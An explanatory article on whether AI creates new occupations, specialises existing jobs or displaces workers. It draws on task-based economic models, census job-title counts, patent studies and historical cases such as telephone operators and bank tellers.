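# Does AI create new occupations or reshape existing ones? Job creation, specialisation and displacement

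## Tasks, jobs, occupations and new work

Artificial intelligence is the latest of many technologies to take over part of people's work, after mechanical looms, automatic telephone exchanges and accounting software. Together, those earlier technologies put some people out of work, changed what others did and created new kinds of work, and economists have argued for generations about how these effects balance. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes called the gloomiest possibility "technological unemployment". Economists now argue about whether, when AI takes over some of a person's tasks, that person or somebody else ends up in a new occupation, in a changed version of an old one, or without a job.

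Where training money should go depends on whether AI mainly creates occupations or changes existing ones. If it mainly creates them, colleges need new courses and displaced workers need a way into the new occupations. If it mainly changes them, workers such as bookkeepers and nurses need to learn new tasks in their current jobs. The two efforts may differ greatly in size. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to move to new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million that depends largely on how fast firms adopt automation. It also projects that more than 70 per cent of all workers could find new tasks taking up over 15 per cent of their time.

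Employers face the question when they decide whether to advertise for a new kind of specialist or rewrite the job descriptions of existing staff. Forecasters who assume that AI eliminates every occupation it affects could be wrong by tens of millions of jobs.

### From tasks to occupations

A task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan, reconciling an invoice or taking a blood sample. A job is the set of tasks that one employer gives to one worker. An occupation is a category of similar jobs that workers, employers and statisticians recognise as one kind of work. ESCO's *Occupation*, a page of the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, gives the example of managing the development of the ventilation system for an aircraft, the Superfly 900. This is a job, and it could belong to either of two occupations, "project manager" or "aircraft engine specialist".

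An occupation usually covers many job titles. A hospital may employ a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", but that person is officially a registered nurse, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. American agencies classify jobs by duties, so two people with the same title can also be in different occupations.

People often use "task", "job" and "occupation" interchangeably, which makes forecasts worse. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* states, "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job." Strictly, radiology is an occupation and each radiologist's post is a job. A machine's skill at reading scans is not enough to predict the number of radiologists, which also depends on whether hospitals can separate reading scans from the rest of the post and what radiologists do with the time this frees up.

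Economists use "new work" to mean job titles that appear for the first time in the US Census Bureau's title index, the list its coders use to sort people's written descriptions of their occupations. An increase in the number of ordinary electricians therefore doesn't count as new work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) give the examples of the fingernail technician, which entered the index in 2000, and the solar photovoltaic electrician, which entered in 2018. People looked after nails and wired buildings long before then, and the economists point out that much new work is new expertise within an old activity, or a niche that has grown large enough for its own name.

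The term "new work" therefore covers both new occupations and specialised versions of existing ones. A solar electrician counts as new work, but is also a specialised version of an occupation over a century old. A new title also doesn't reliably date a new occupation. "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" entered the index in 2000, more than two decades before the present boom (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*).

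Specialisation means that a worker does fewer kinds of task, usually with deeper expertise in them. A solicitor who once handled wills, divorces and house sales and now handles only wills has specialised but is still in the same occupation, very possibly with the same job title.

### What technology does to tasks

Automation is technology that takes over a worker's tasks, while augmentation raises the output or value of those tasks without taking them over. Autor and colleagues sorted a century of American patents by comparing their text with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it matched what an occupation produces and as automation if it matched the tasks its workers perform, so a patent could be both. For example, a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it matched what nail technicians sell, and a 1976 patent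 for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation because it matched what mail handlers do.

When machines take over tasks that people used to do, demand for labour falls, which economists call the displacement effect. Telephone operators are the textbook case. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the American telephone network, introduced mechanical switching city by city. Autor and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of the change. When new tasks appear for people to do, demand for labour rises, which is called the reinstatement effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples. The two terms owe much to *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats employment as the outcome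 of a race between the two effects, with productivity growth also adding to demand as output gets cheaper.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or greatly speed up. The usual test comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which assessed whether a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time needed for each of some 19,000 tasks at the same quality. The paper estimated that about 19 per cent of American workers might see at least half their tasks affected. The researchers stated that their measure did not separate technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, although readers have often taken such figures for a count of jobs at risk. If a language model halves the time a lawyer spends drafting a contract, that task is exposed whether the firm then dismisses lawyers or takes on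 more clients.

The count also depends on which tasks are treated as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the 2023 ratings to recalculate how many Americans work in occupations with an exposure score above one half. The total is 5.5 million if only tasks that a language model can speed up by itself count, and 74.1 million if tasks that would need further software, integration or image recognition also count in full. Data cannot settle how much weight to give this second group, because that depends on how much of an unrealised speed-up to call exposure today. The scores of some occupations also changed greatly in the paper's own newer ratings, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

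### One accounts office

An accounts office might have 100 clerks who each split the week equally between five tasks: entering invoices, matching them to purchase orders, answering suppliers' queries, sorting out exceptions (invoices that do not match), and reconciling the accounts at the end of the month. Each task then takes the time of 20 clerks. If AI takes over the entering and matching, 60 clerks' worth of work is left.

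What happens next depends on the firm and its customers as much as on the software.

| What the firm does | People | Kinds of task per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5 |
| Same volume, clerks share what is left | 60 | 3 |
| Volume grows 1.67 times | 100 | 3 |
| Same volume, specialists divide what is left | 60 (20 on each task) | 1 |
| Same volume, clerks take on three tasks from another department, worth 40 clerks' time | 100 | 6 |
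| Same volume, five people hold a new job checking the AI | 65 | 3 for clerks, 1 for checkers |

The first two outcomes follow a simple rule. If AI takes a share *s* of the work and the volume of business grows by a factor *g*, the office needs 100 × (1 − *s*) × *g* clerks. To keep all 100, volume must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 1.25 if AI takes one of the five tasks, 1.67 if it takes two, and 5 if it takes four. Because the required growth rises slowly at first and then steeply, two economists who agree on the mechanism can still disagree about employment if one expects AI to take a third of the tasks and the other expects it to take nearly all of them.

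Whether volume grows that much depends on demand. Suppose the office keeps the books of other companies, wages are its only cost, the AI is free, and the office passes on the whole saving. The price of processing an invoice falls by 40 per cent, so at 1.67 times the volume customers spend the same as before (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1). The 100 clerks therefore keep their jobs if total spending on the service holds steady. If the AI costs money, spending has to rise by the amount of its bill. This condition is hard to meet for invoices, since few companies will want two-thirds more of them just because processing is cheaper. Some small firms that did their own books might start to pay for the service, though.

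Taking on another department's tasks saves the clerks' jobs, but it does less for employment than it appears from the table. If 40 people in the sales department used to do those tasks, the surplus is now in sales instead. Displacement removed 40 clerks' worth of work, and the reinstatement effect brought back five clerks' worth through the new task of checking.

An actual office would probably show several of these outcomes at once. Suppose volume rises by a quarter, so that the three remaining tasks need 75 clerks. Fifteen clerks now handle only exceptions. Another 70 do all three remaining tasks, along with credit checks, payment reminders and cash forecasts. These small additional tasks come from the sales department and add ten clerks' worth of work. Five more people check the AI. The office now employs 90 people, ten fewer than before.

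Whether this case counts as new occupations or specialisation depends on the proportion of workers affected and on how finely jobs are classified. Of the 90 workers, 20 (22 per cent) have new job titles, as exceptions specialists or AI checkers. At most five are in a new official occupation, and quite possibly none, because statisticians may well decide that checking invoices is what accounting clerks have always done. American census statistics group about 30,000 job titles into several hundred occupation codes, as Autor and colleagues explain, so most new titles fall under an existing code. Of the 90 workers, 70 have broader jobs than before, with six kinds of task instead of five.

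The arithmetic leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) traced the employment and wages of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that computers could take over, across roughly four decades. Accounting clerks' employment fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent. Inventory clerks' employment grew by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. Their explanation is that accounting software removed the filing and the sums and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job, whereas scanners and stock systems removed the difficult calculations and left the counting and stacking, which many more people could do.

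In the imaginary office, then, the effect depends on which two tasks AI takes over. If it took the exceptions and the reconciliation, the firm would still need 60 clerks at the old volume, but it could hire them from a much larger pool and would probably pay them less. On the same evidence, Autor and Thompson warn against retraining workers merely because AI can do some of their tasks, since their pay may be about to rise. That seems right for the accounting clerks who stayed, but it offers little to those whose posts disappeared, a third of the total. Because the less expert clerks were the most likely to leave, part of the 39 per cent may also reflect who remained in the occupation rather than higher pay for any particular clerk.

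### Four views

Four views of AI and work differ over which outcome will dominate. On the creation view, AI will bring in enough new kinds of work, requiring new and scarce expertise, to make up for the tasks it takes over, as earlier technologies did. On the specialisation view, most people will stay in existing occupations and do fewer things in them, with more skill. On the broadening view, AI will let one person do competently what used to take several, so jobs will absorb tasks from related jobs. On the displacement view, AI will take over tasks faster than new ones appear for people, and employers will need fewer workers overall. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

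## The case that technology creates new occupations

Economists have long had an answer to the fear that machines will leave too little work. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss dismissed the belief in a fixed amount of work as the "theory of the Lump of Labour". The usual argument against that belief is that better machines make people richer, and richer people buy more, which somebody has to produce. But in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor and colleagues point out that demand for labour keeps up with productivity only if workers keep receiving the same share of national income. In the United States that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. If machines take over whole tasks, much of the extra spending can go to the owners of the machines.

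Economic growth alone is therefore not enough to support the creation view. Its supporters argue that technology also creates new tasks, that people rather than machines do these tasks first, and that some of them become occupations. The evidence comes mostly from eighty years of American census records.

### New tasks in theory

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, turned this argument into a model. In its simplest form, the tasks that produce national output lie on a line of length one, from *N* − 1 to *N*. People's advantage over machines increases along the line. Machines do every task below a point *I*, and people do the rest. Buyers spend the same amount on every equal stretch of the line, however cheap the tasks there become. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is therefore *N* − *I*, the length of the line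 that people cover.

When *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.4, the tasks run from 0 to 1, machines do those up to 0.4, and workers receive 0.6 of national income. If a new technology lets machines also do the tasks between 0.4 and 0.5, the labour share falls to 0.5. If new tasks then raise *N* to 1.1, people do everything from 0.5 to 1.1 and the labour share returns to 0.6. The new tasks replace the oldest ones, those from 0 to 0.1. Machines did all of these, so workers lose nothing when they disappear.

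Wages depend on total output as well as on labour's share of it. In the model the average wage is *W* = (*N* − *I*) × *Y* / *L*, where *Y* is output and *L* is the number of workers. Automation shrinks labour's share, *N* − *I*, but raises output, because firms adopt machines only where they are cheaper. The table below uses an assumed 5 per cent rise in output from automation and no further rise from the new tasks.

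| Stage | *N* | *I* | Labour share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take over the tasks from 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 105 | 52.5 |
| New tasks appear | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 105 | 63 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to reach 120 to bring total wages back to 60. A technology that takes over a tenth of all tasks would raise output that much only if machines did those tasks at roughly a sixth of what people cost, since even that saving raises output by about 0.1 × ln 6 ≈ 0.18 in log terms. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore regard new tasks as a more powerful counterweight to automation than productivity growth. In their later paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, they state that new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

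Historical evidence somewhat favours models that include the creation of new tasks. If machines only took tasks away, labour's share of income would fall steadily and people would crowd into fewer and fewer activities. Autor and colleagues observe that labour's share has instead risen and fallen over the decades, and that the variety of work has grown in medicine, software, finance, entertainment and personal care while employment has shrunk in farming, textiles and mining.

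A weak point in the model is its assumption that people do the new tasks first. If machines could do the tasks between 1.0 and 1.1 as soon as they appeared, people would cover only the stretch from 0.5 to 1.0, and the labour share would stay at 0.5 however many new tasks arrived. The assumption was safe for most past technologies, since a power loom could not repair power looms. It is less safe for AI, because one AI system may well be able to check the invoices another has processed. The economist Daniel Susskind has modelled the extreme case, in which machines take over an ever larger set of tasks and the labour share falls towards zero.

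This simple version of the model also does not guarantee that *N* rises as fast as *I*. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks had arrived more slowly since the late 1980s, and they warn that a shortage of the skills needed for new technologies can delay the adjustment. The model explains how technology could create enough new work, but data are needed to find out how often it has.

### How much new work there is

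No agency counts tasks, so economists use the Census Bureau's index of job titles as a substitute. When several of the job descriptions people write on census forms fit no existing title, coders tell their managers, who add a title if it is distinct and common enough. The index therefore lags behind the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

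The Bureau doesn't mark which titles are new, so for *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, first with software and then by hand. They excluded rewordings such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already listed. As a check, they searched for the titles in Google's collection of digitised books, and found that the typical new title entered the index in or shortly before the decade when books used it most. Many new titles had little to do with machines. "Tattooer" was added in 1950, "Hypnotherapist" in 1980 and "Drama therapist" in 2018.

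The index records new kinds of work but not the disappearance of old ones, because the Bureau rarely removes titles that have fallen out of use, in case somebody uses them again. The index can therefore gain many new titles while the number of jobs falls.

The index also doesn't record how many people hold each title. Lin devised the usual way to estimate this in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, a 2009 working paper that became a journal article in 2011. Lin compared successive lists of titles to find new ones, and used official documents to exclude those that agencies had only renamed or recoded. For each census occupation, Lin divided the number of new titles by the total number of titles, and assumed that the same share of the occupation's workers held new ones. If an occupation has 200 titles, of which 10 are new, and employs 400,000 people, the estimate is that 20,000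 of them do new work. Most occupations had no new titles in 2000, but network systems and data communication analysts, the most extreme case, had 29 new titles out of 30, including chat room hosts.

Under this proportionality assumption, a title with a few hundred holders counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Lin recognised that the method will overstate the total if new titles usually have fewer holders than old ones. It could still rank places fairly, which was Lin's main purpose. Lin found more new work in cities that already had many graduates and a wide variety of industries. The only direct check available was a special version of a 1971 survey that coded workers' jobs in great detail. Most of the new titles had few or no workers in it, but the survey was six years older than the list of new titles Lin compared it with.

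Autor and colleagues applied Lin's method to 1940–2018 and found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 held job titles that had entered the index since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. The 60 per cent figure is the best known in this literature, and advocates of the creation view often rely on it.

In 2026 the same economists counted workers in new titles instead of relying on the assumption. They used the confidential job descriptions of 18.36 million workers in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, for 2011 and for 2014 to 2023. Autor and colleagues used software to match each worker's description to the closest index title within the same occupation. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held titles that had entered the index since 1970. A similar count using the full 1950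 census found that 7.2 per cent held titles that had entered since 1930.

On the recent data, Lin's method would have put 32.8 per cent of workers in new titles, while the count found about one in five. The gap was widest in sales, where the method implied 45 per cent and the count found 7 per cent. The two agreed almost exactly for technicians, and for health services, such as nursing aides, the count was higher, at 54 per cent against 43. Most of the difference probably arises because Lin's method treats a new title as if it reached its full size on the day it entered the index.

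The direct count is biased in the other direction. Autor and colleagues counted any weak match to a new title as an old title, because they reasoned that most people do long-established work. They also reclassified vague titles that would have attracted too many matches. The true figure may therefore be somewhat above 18.3 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure comes from the older method, so it is probably too high. If that method overstated the share by the same proportion over the longer period, about a third of workers would be in titles added since 1940 (60 × 18.3 / 32.8 ≈ 33). But titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to gain workers, so the overstatement is probably smaller for them, and the true share may be anywhere between a third and three-fifths. Even a third would be a large part of American employment, though it is no longer clear that most people do new work.

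### What brings new work about

New titles might appear in an occupation because technology made it more valuable, because customers wanted more of what it offers, or because it was already growing. *New Frontiers* contains the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. Autor and colleagues started with their augmentation and automation matches between patents and occupations. For each decade they kept the closest 15 per cent of matches, gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, and added them up for each occupation.

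Occupations that attract many automation patents also tend to attract many augmentation patents. The correlation was 0.63 for 1940 to 1980 and 0.74 for 1980 to 2018. The test therefore depends on occupations with much more of one kind than their level of the other would suggest. After 1980, machinists, cabinetmakers and radiologic technologists (who operate X-ray and other scanning machines) had a lot of automation for their level of augmentation, while industrial engineers had the reverse. A single patent can also augment one occupation and automate another. Patents from the 2010s that augmented the work of computer scientists often automated the work of clerks. For example, one for storing confidential information matched the tasks of billing clerks.

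When Autor and colleagues compared occupations by both augmentation and automation patents, those with 10 per cent more augmentation patents had about 2 per cent more new titles over a decade. Automation patents were not reliably associated with new titles. This fits the theory, in which automation moves the point *I* and only new kinds of output move *N*.

This correlation could still mislead. If people suddenly wanted more dental care, inventors might patent more dental devices and dentists might specialise more, without either causing the other. To address this, the economists used breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Fields of technology with more breakthroughs had more patents of all kinds twenty years later. These fields had not been patenting unusually heavily in the decade before the breakthroughs, which suggests that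 the breakthroughs started the increase rather than followed it.

Autor and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the part of the later flow of patents predicted by each occupation's exposure to breakthroughs two decades earlier. Again, 10 per cent more augmentation patents led to about 2 per cent more new titles, and automation patents had no clear effect. Over a decade, an occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained about 0.36 per cent more jobs than it otherwise would have, and one with 10 per cent more automation patents lost about 0.42 per cent. The pattern held inside and outside manufacturing.

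This is good evidence that some inventions create specialised work, but it assumes that old breakthroughs affected an occupation only through the patents that followed them. That assumption could fail if, for instance, a breakthrough in electronics changed what consumers bought as well as what inventors patented. Autor and colleagues measured whether industrial engineers gained jobs relative to machinists in the same industry. Comparisons between occupations cannot establish whether the economy as a whole gained more jobs from augmentation than it lost to automation.

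They did find that the balance had shifted. The table gives their estimates of how 10 per cent more patents of each kind changed an occupation's employment over a decade.

| Kind of patent | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |

On these figures, an occupation that received 10 per cent more of both kinds would have gained about a quarter of a per cent in the earlier period and lost nearly as much in the later one. The estimates for 1940 to 1980 are so imprecise that the change in either row could be due to chance. Simpler regressions that do not use the breakthroughs show the same shift with much less uncertainty, but they are more open to the objection about dental care. In *The race between automation and new work*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, the economists conclude only tentatively that automation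 may be pulling ahead.

Trade and demographic change also affect how many new job titles appear. From the early 1990s, competition from Chinese imports cut demand for the products of many American factories. Occupations more exposed to this competition gained fewer new titles, though they had shown no such shortfall in the 1970s and 1980s. New titles appeared faster where changes in the population's age structure raised demand for what an occupation provides, especially among housekeepers, waiters, food preparation workers and practical nurses. Few inventions augmented these jobs, so a theory based on technology alone would leave out much of the new work open to people without degrees.

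Government spending can have the same effect. During the Second World War, the United States paid for large factories to make military equipment, and Garin and Rothbaum had already found that the counties that received them had lasting growth in jobs and earnings. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues examined whether the factories also created new work. They compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, excluding the neighbours of plant counties and the main manufacturing centres, which left 1,403 counties.

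In 1940, before the plants, the two groups had almost the same share of workers in new titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the plant counties, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Nearly all the difference came from titles linked to technology. Local workers benefited too. Those who had lived in a plant county in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than comparable workers elsewhere to hold a new title in 1950, wherever they then lived. The average likelihood was 5.7 per cent.

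Because the two groups were similar in 1940, the plants probably caused the difference. But the effect is small, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for only part of the rise in lifetime earnings that Garin and Rothbaum found. It also came from an exceptional surge in demand. A company that adopts AI to do the same amount of work with fewer people does not create comparable demand, though its customers may if prices fall far enough.

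### Who does new work, and what it pays

New occupations help displaced workers only if those workers can get into them. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across the economy much like existing work, and a large part of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Autor and colleagues found that after 1980 new work became scarce in construction, transport, production and clerical jobs. New work in professional occupations fully offset this loss for graduates. For people without a degree, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional jobs.

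The direct count shows the same change. More than four in ten workers with new job titles were in production or clerical occupations in 1950, whereas in the recent data more than four in ten were in professional or managerial ones. A typist displaced in the 1950s might have found a new kind of office job at similar pay, but for an equivalent worker now, the new work nearby is more likely to require a degree or pay less.

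Autor and colleagues found that people with an advanced degree were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high-school graduates of the same age, sex and race in the same occupation, industry and county. Women were 1.1 points more likely than men to hold one, Black workers were 0.7 points less likely than white workers, and the self-employed were 3 points less likely than employees.

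The economists also report that people under 30 are the most likely to do new work. Within occupations, they lead people aged 30 to 54 by only about 0.4 points, and without adjusting for occupation, people aged 30 to 54 are ahead. Supporters of the creation view therefore have stronger evidence that new work favours the educated than that it favours the young.

Workers with new job titles earn more, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. The table gives the gap in log points, which are close to percentages when the gap is small.

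| Compared with workers in older titles who have the same... | 2011–2023 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| year of survey only | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| occupation | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| occupation, education, age, sex, race and similar traits | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| all of these, plus industry and county | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Most of the raw gap therefore exists because new titles cluster in occupations that already pay well. A person with a new title can expect to earn about 2 per cent more than a similar colleague with an old one, or roughly $1,100 on a salary of $60,000. Somebody who moves into a better-paid occupation may gain far more, but mostly because of the occupation.

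The wage premium for new job titles is larger when the title arose from technology. Autor and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether each new title arose from technology or from demand for more specific services. The model attributed 55 per cent of them to technology, including wind turbine erector and database administrator, and put conference planner in the other group. The researchers classified 100 randomly chosen titles themselves and agreed with the model on 95 per cent of them. With all controls included, workers in technology-linked new titles earned 3.8 log points more than those in older titles, while workers in other new titles earned 1.0 log points more.

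Autor and colleagues attribute the premium to scarce expertise. On their account, expertise has market value only if it is needed to produce something people will pay for and few people have it. New work usually meets both conditions. A title enters the index only after enough people earn a living from the work, and because the work is new, few others know how to do it. As more people learn, the expertise becomes less scarce and the premium should shrink, though more slowly where the skills are hard to acquire.

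This is why the economists distinguish new work from more work. A town that needs twice as many drivers can probably recruit people who already know how to drive. When hospitals first needed people to run a new kind of scanner, nobody had the skill, and those who learned it early could ask for higher pay. If AI creates new work like this, the jobs may also pay better. If it mostly creates more of the work that many people can already do, the number of jobs may hold up while pay does not.

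The theory predicts that recent titles pay more than older ones, and they do. The next table shows the pay difference, in log points and with all the controls, between workers in each generation of new titles and workers in titles that already existed in 1970.

| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
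| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

The pay premium seems to disappear after about forty years. But the data come from a single stretch of years, so each generation of job titles appears at only one age. The titles of the 1970s may once have paid 5 per cent extra and then lost that premium, or they may never have paid much extra and the titles of the 2000s are unusual. Autor and colleagues argue for the first explanation because the same decline appears in both columns, and they see no reason why recent titles of both kinds should be inherently better paid.

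That argument is reasonable but not decisive. If employers increasingly gave fashionable titles to staff they already paid well, recent titles would look better paid in both columns, regardless of any change in expertise. Following one generation of titles over several decades would settle the matter, but the study has no survey between 1950 and 2011. Even if the premium fades, the economists cannot tell whether more people have learned the skill or fewer customers want it. The difference matters to a worker deciding whether to retrain, who would face more competition in the first case and a shrinking occupation in the second.

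Another doubt is that more capable workers may get the new jobs, and they would have earned more in the old ones too. The controls account for schooling and age but not for talent or ambition. Autor and colleagues addressed this by linking the records of 1.8 million people across the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those who held a new title in 1940, 19 per cent held one in 1950 too, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. Some had moved to a title that did not exist in 1940, which suggests either that experience of new work helps people find more of it or that a certain kind of person seeks it out.

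Pay in the linked records is weak evidence of real learning. In 1950, workers with a new job title earned 3.6 log points more than similar people, and those who had held one in 1940 earned a further 1.0. Controlling for each person's 1940 earnings lowered the premium for current new work only to 3.4, though it should have removed most of the gap if talent were the whole explanation. The premium for past new work fell to 0.7 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

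Earnings in a single year are a rough guide to ability, especially for people who were young in 1940. The linked sample is also unrepresentative. Matching by surname found men much more often than women, and the premium in the sample was nearly twice as large as in the full 1950 data. Selection probably explains part of the 2 per cent premium, but the study's data are not enough to determine how much.

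### The index and generative AI

The Census Bureau last updated the index in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. In survey data from 2019 onwards, the matching software assigned anyone with a newer job to the nearest title on the 2018 list. Someone who wrote "prompt engineer" in 2023 would count as another kind of engineer or analyst, quite possibly under an older title. The figure of 18.3 per cent therefore excludes the new job titles brought by generative AI, which may or may not amount to new occupations.

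The case that AI will create occupations therefore rests on precedent, but in the past only inventions that improved what an occupation produced led to new job titles. Autor and colleagues leave open how far AI will do this, and note that their method could be applied to AI patents, which are plentiful. Most of the classification is already done, but an answer for generative AI would also need a newer list of job titles to compare with the patents.

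Past growth also gives a rough idea of how quickly employment in new job titles builds up. Titles introduced over five decades employed 18.3 per cent of recent workers, and titles introduced over two decades employed 7.2 per cent of workers in 1950, so each decade's titles came to employ a little under 4 per cent on average. At that rate, five years of new titles would employ about 2 per cent of the workforce, though Autor and colleagues caution that the growth is unlikely to be even. If unemployment rose to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, as Dario Amodei has said it could, employment in new titles would have to grow several times faster than in the past to absorb those who lost their jobs, unless existing occupations took on many of them.

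## The case that AI makes existing jobs more specialised

Supporters of the specialisation view expect most of AI's effect to come from employers dividing up the tasks of existing occupations differently. An employer can do this within months, while new job titles take decades to fill. Their argument starts from the division of labour, the opening subject of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776).

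In that first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, Smith describes a workshop where ten men shared the eighteen or so operations of making a pin, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and grinding the point. They made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. Smith attributed the gain to practice, to the time saved by not changing tools and places, and to the machines that people invent when they think about one operation all day. Farming gained less, because ploughing, sowing and reaping fall in different seasons and one person usually did all of them.

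### What stops jobs from getting narrower

Later economists agreed with Smith that specialisation stops mainly where the market is too small to keep a specialist busy. Becker and Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), argued that the usual limit is the cost of combining specialists' work. This coordination cost includes the time and errors from passing work between people, as well as shirking and disputes over who gets what.

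Their example is the paediatrician. A doctor who treated only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Most paediatricians therefore treat all childhood diseases except those, such as cancer, that take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat. Similarly, a historian who specialised in only a few years of history would have to keep consulting colleagues who studied the years on either side.

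In Becker and Murphy's model, each person in a team of *n* does 1/*n* of a fixed range of tasks. Output per person rises with *n*, because people who do fewer tasks have more time to get good at each. Coordination cost per person also rises with *n*. A team is the best size when one more specialist would add as much to cost as to output.

In a simple illustrative version, the gain is *b*√*n* and the cost is *cn*. Net output per person is then *b*√*n* − *cn*, which is highest when *b*/(2√*n*) = *c*, or *n* = (*b*/2*c*)². The table uses *b* = 8.

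| Specialists in the team | Share of the tasks each person does | Net output per person, *c* = 2 | Net output per person, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/4 | **8** | 12 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 0 | **16** |
| 25 | 1/25 | −10 | 15 |

Halving the coordination cost raises the best number of specialists from 4 to 16. If AI makes it much easier to pass work between people, firms could divide jobs far more finely than they do now, even if AI did none of the tasks itself.

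AI may make jobs more specialised by making it easier to divide work between people. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models workers who have to reconstruct what the previous person did when they receive a piece of work. In this model, AI that reduces the loss of context can change which tasks make up a job without automating any of them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that a worker who only checks AI output needs less skill and costs less to keep waiting during a hand-off, which weakens one reason for giving several tasks to the same person.

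AI may also change *b*, the gain from specialising. Becker and Murphy thought that growing knowledge had raised it. They estimated that probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States by the late twentieth. But if AI lets a general solicitor draft a trust deed nearly as well as a specialist, *b* falls. If *b* and *c* both halve, the best number of specialists stays at 4, and if *b* falls faster than *c*, jobs get broader. The specialisation view therefore holds only if AI cuts the cost of hand-offs proportionally more than it cuts the advantage of deep expertise.

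### Occupations that changed and survived

History supports the weaker claim that occupations change their content much more often than they disappear. Bank tellers are the usual example. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) uses the spread of cash machines to argue that technology moves workers into different jobs more than it replaces them. Timothy Taylor's summary of the data on the blog Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015), reports that the number of tellers held steady or rose slightly as the machines arrived.

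Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent, so the total number of tellers changed little (0.65 × 1.4 ≈ 0.9). Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, and deregulation had allowed banks to open more of them. Tellers counted less cash and spent more time selling the bank's other products.

Teller employment has since fallen from roughly 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects it to keep falling. The most likely cause is online and mobile banking, which gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Banks had responded to cash machines by opening more branches, and that growth protected tellers' jobs until demand for branches fell. The tellers' history is good evidence that an occupation can outlive the automation of its main task, but not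 that it will do so indefinitely.

In a 2016 working paper, Bessen also traced what happened to the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. By 2010, some had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, such as boarding-house keepers, and a few because newer technology had made the service obsolete, such as telegraph operators. Only one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because machines took over the work. This count covers occupations, not the number of people working in them, though it is often quoted as reassurance. Telephone operators, for example, were still on the census list in 2010, long after most of their jobs had gone.

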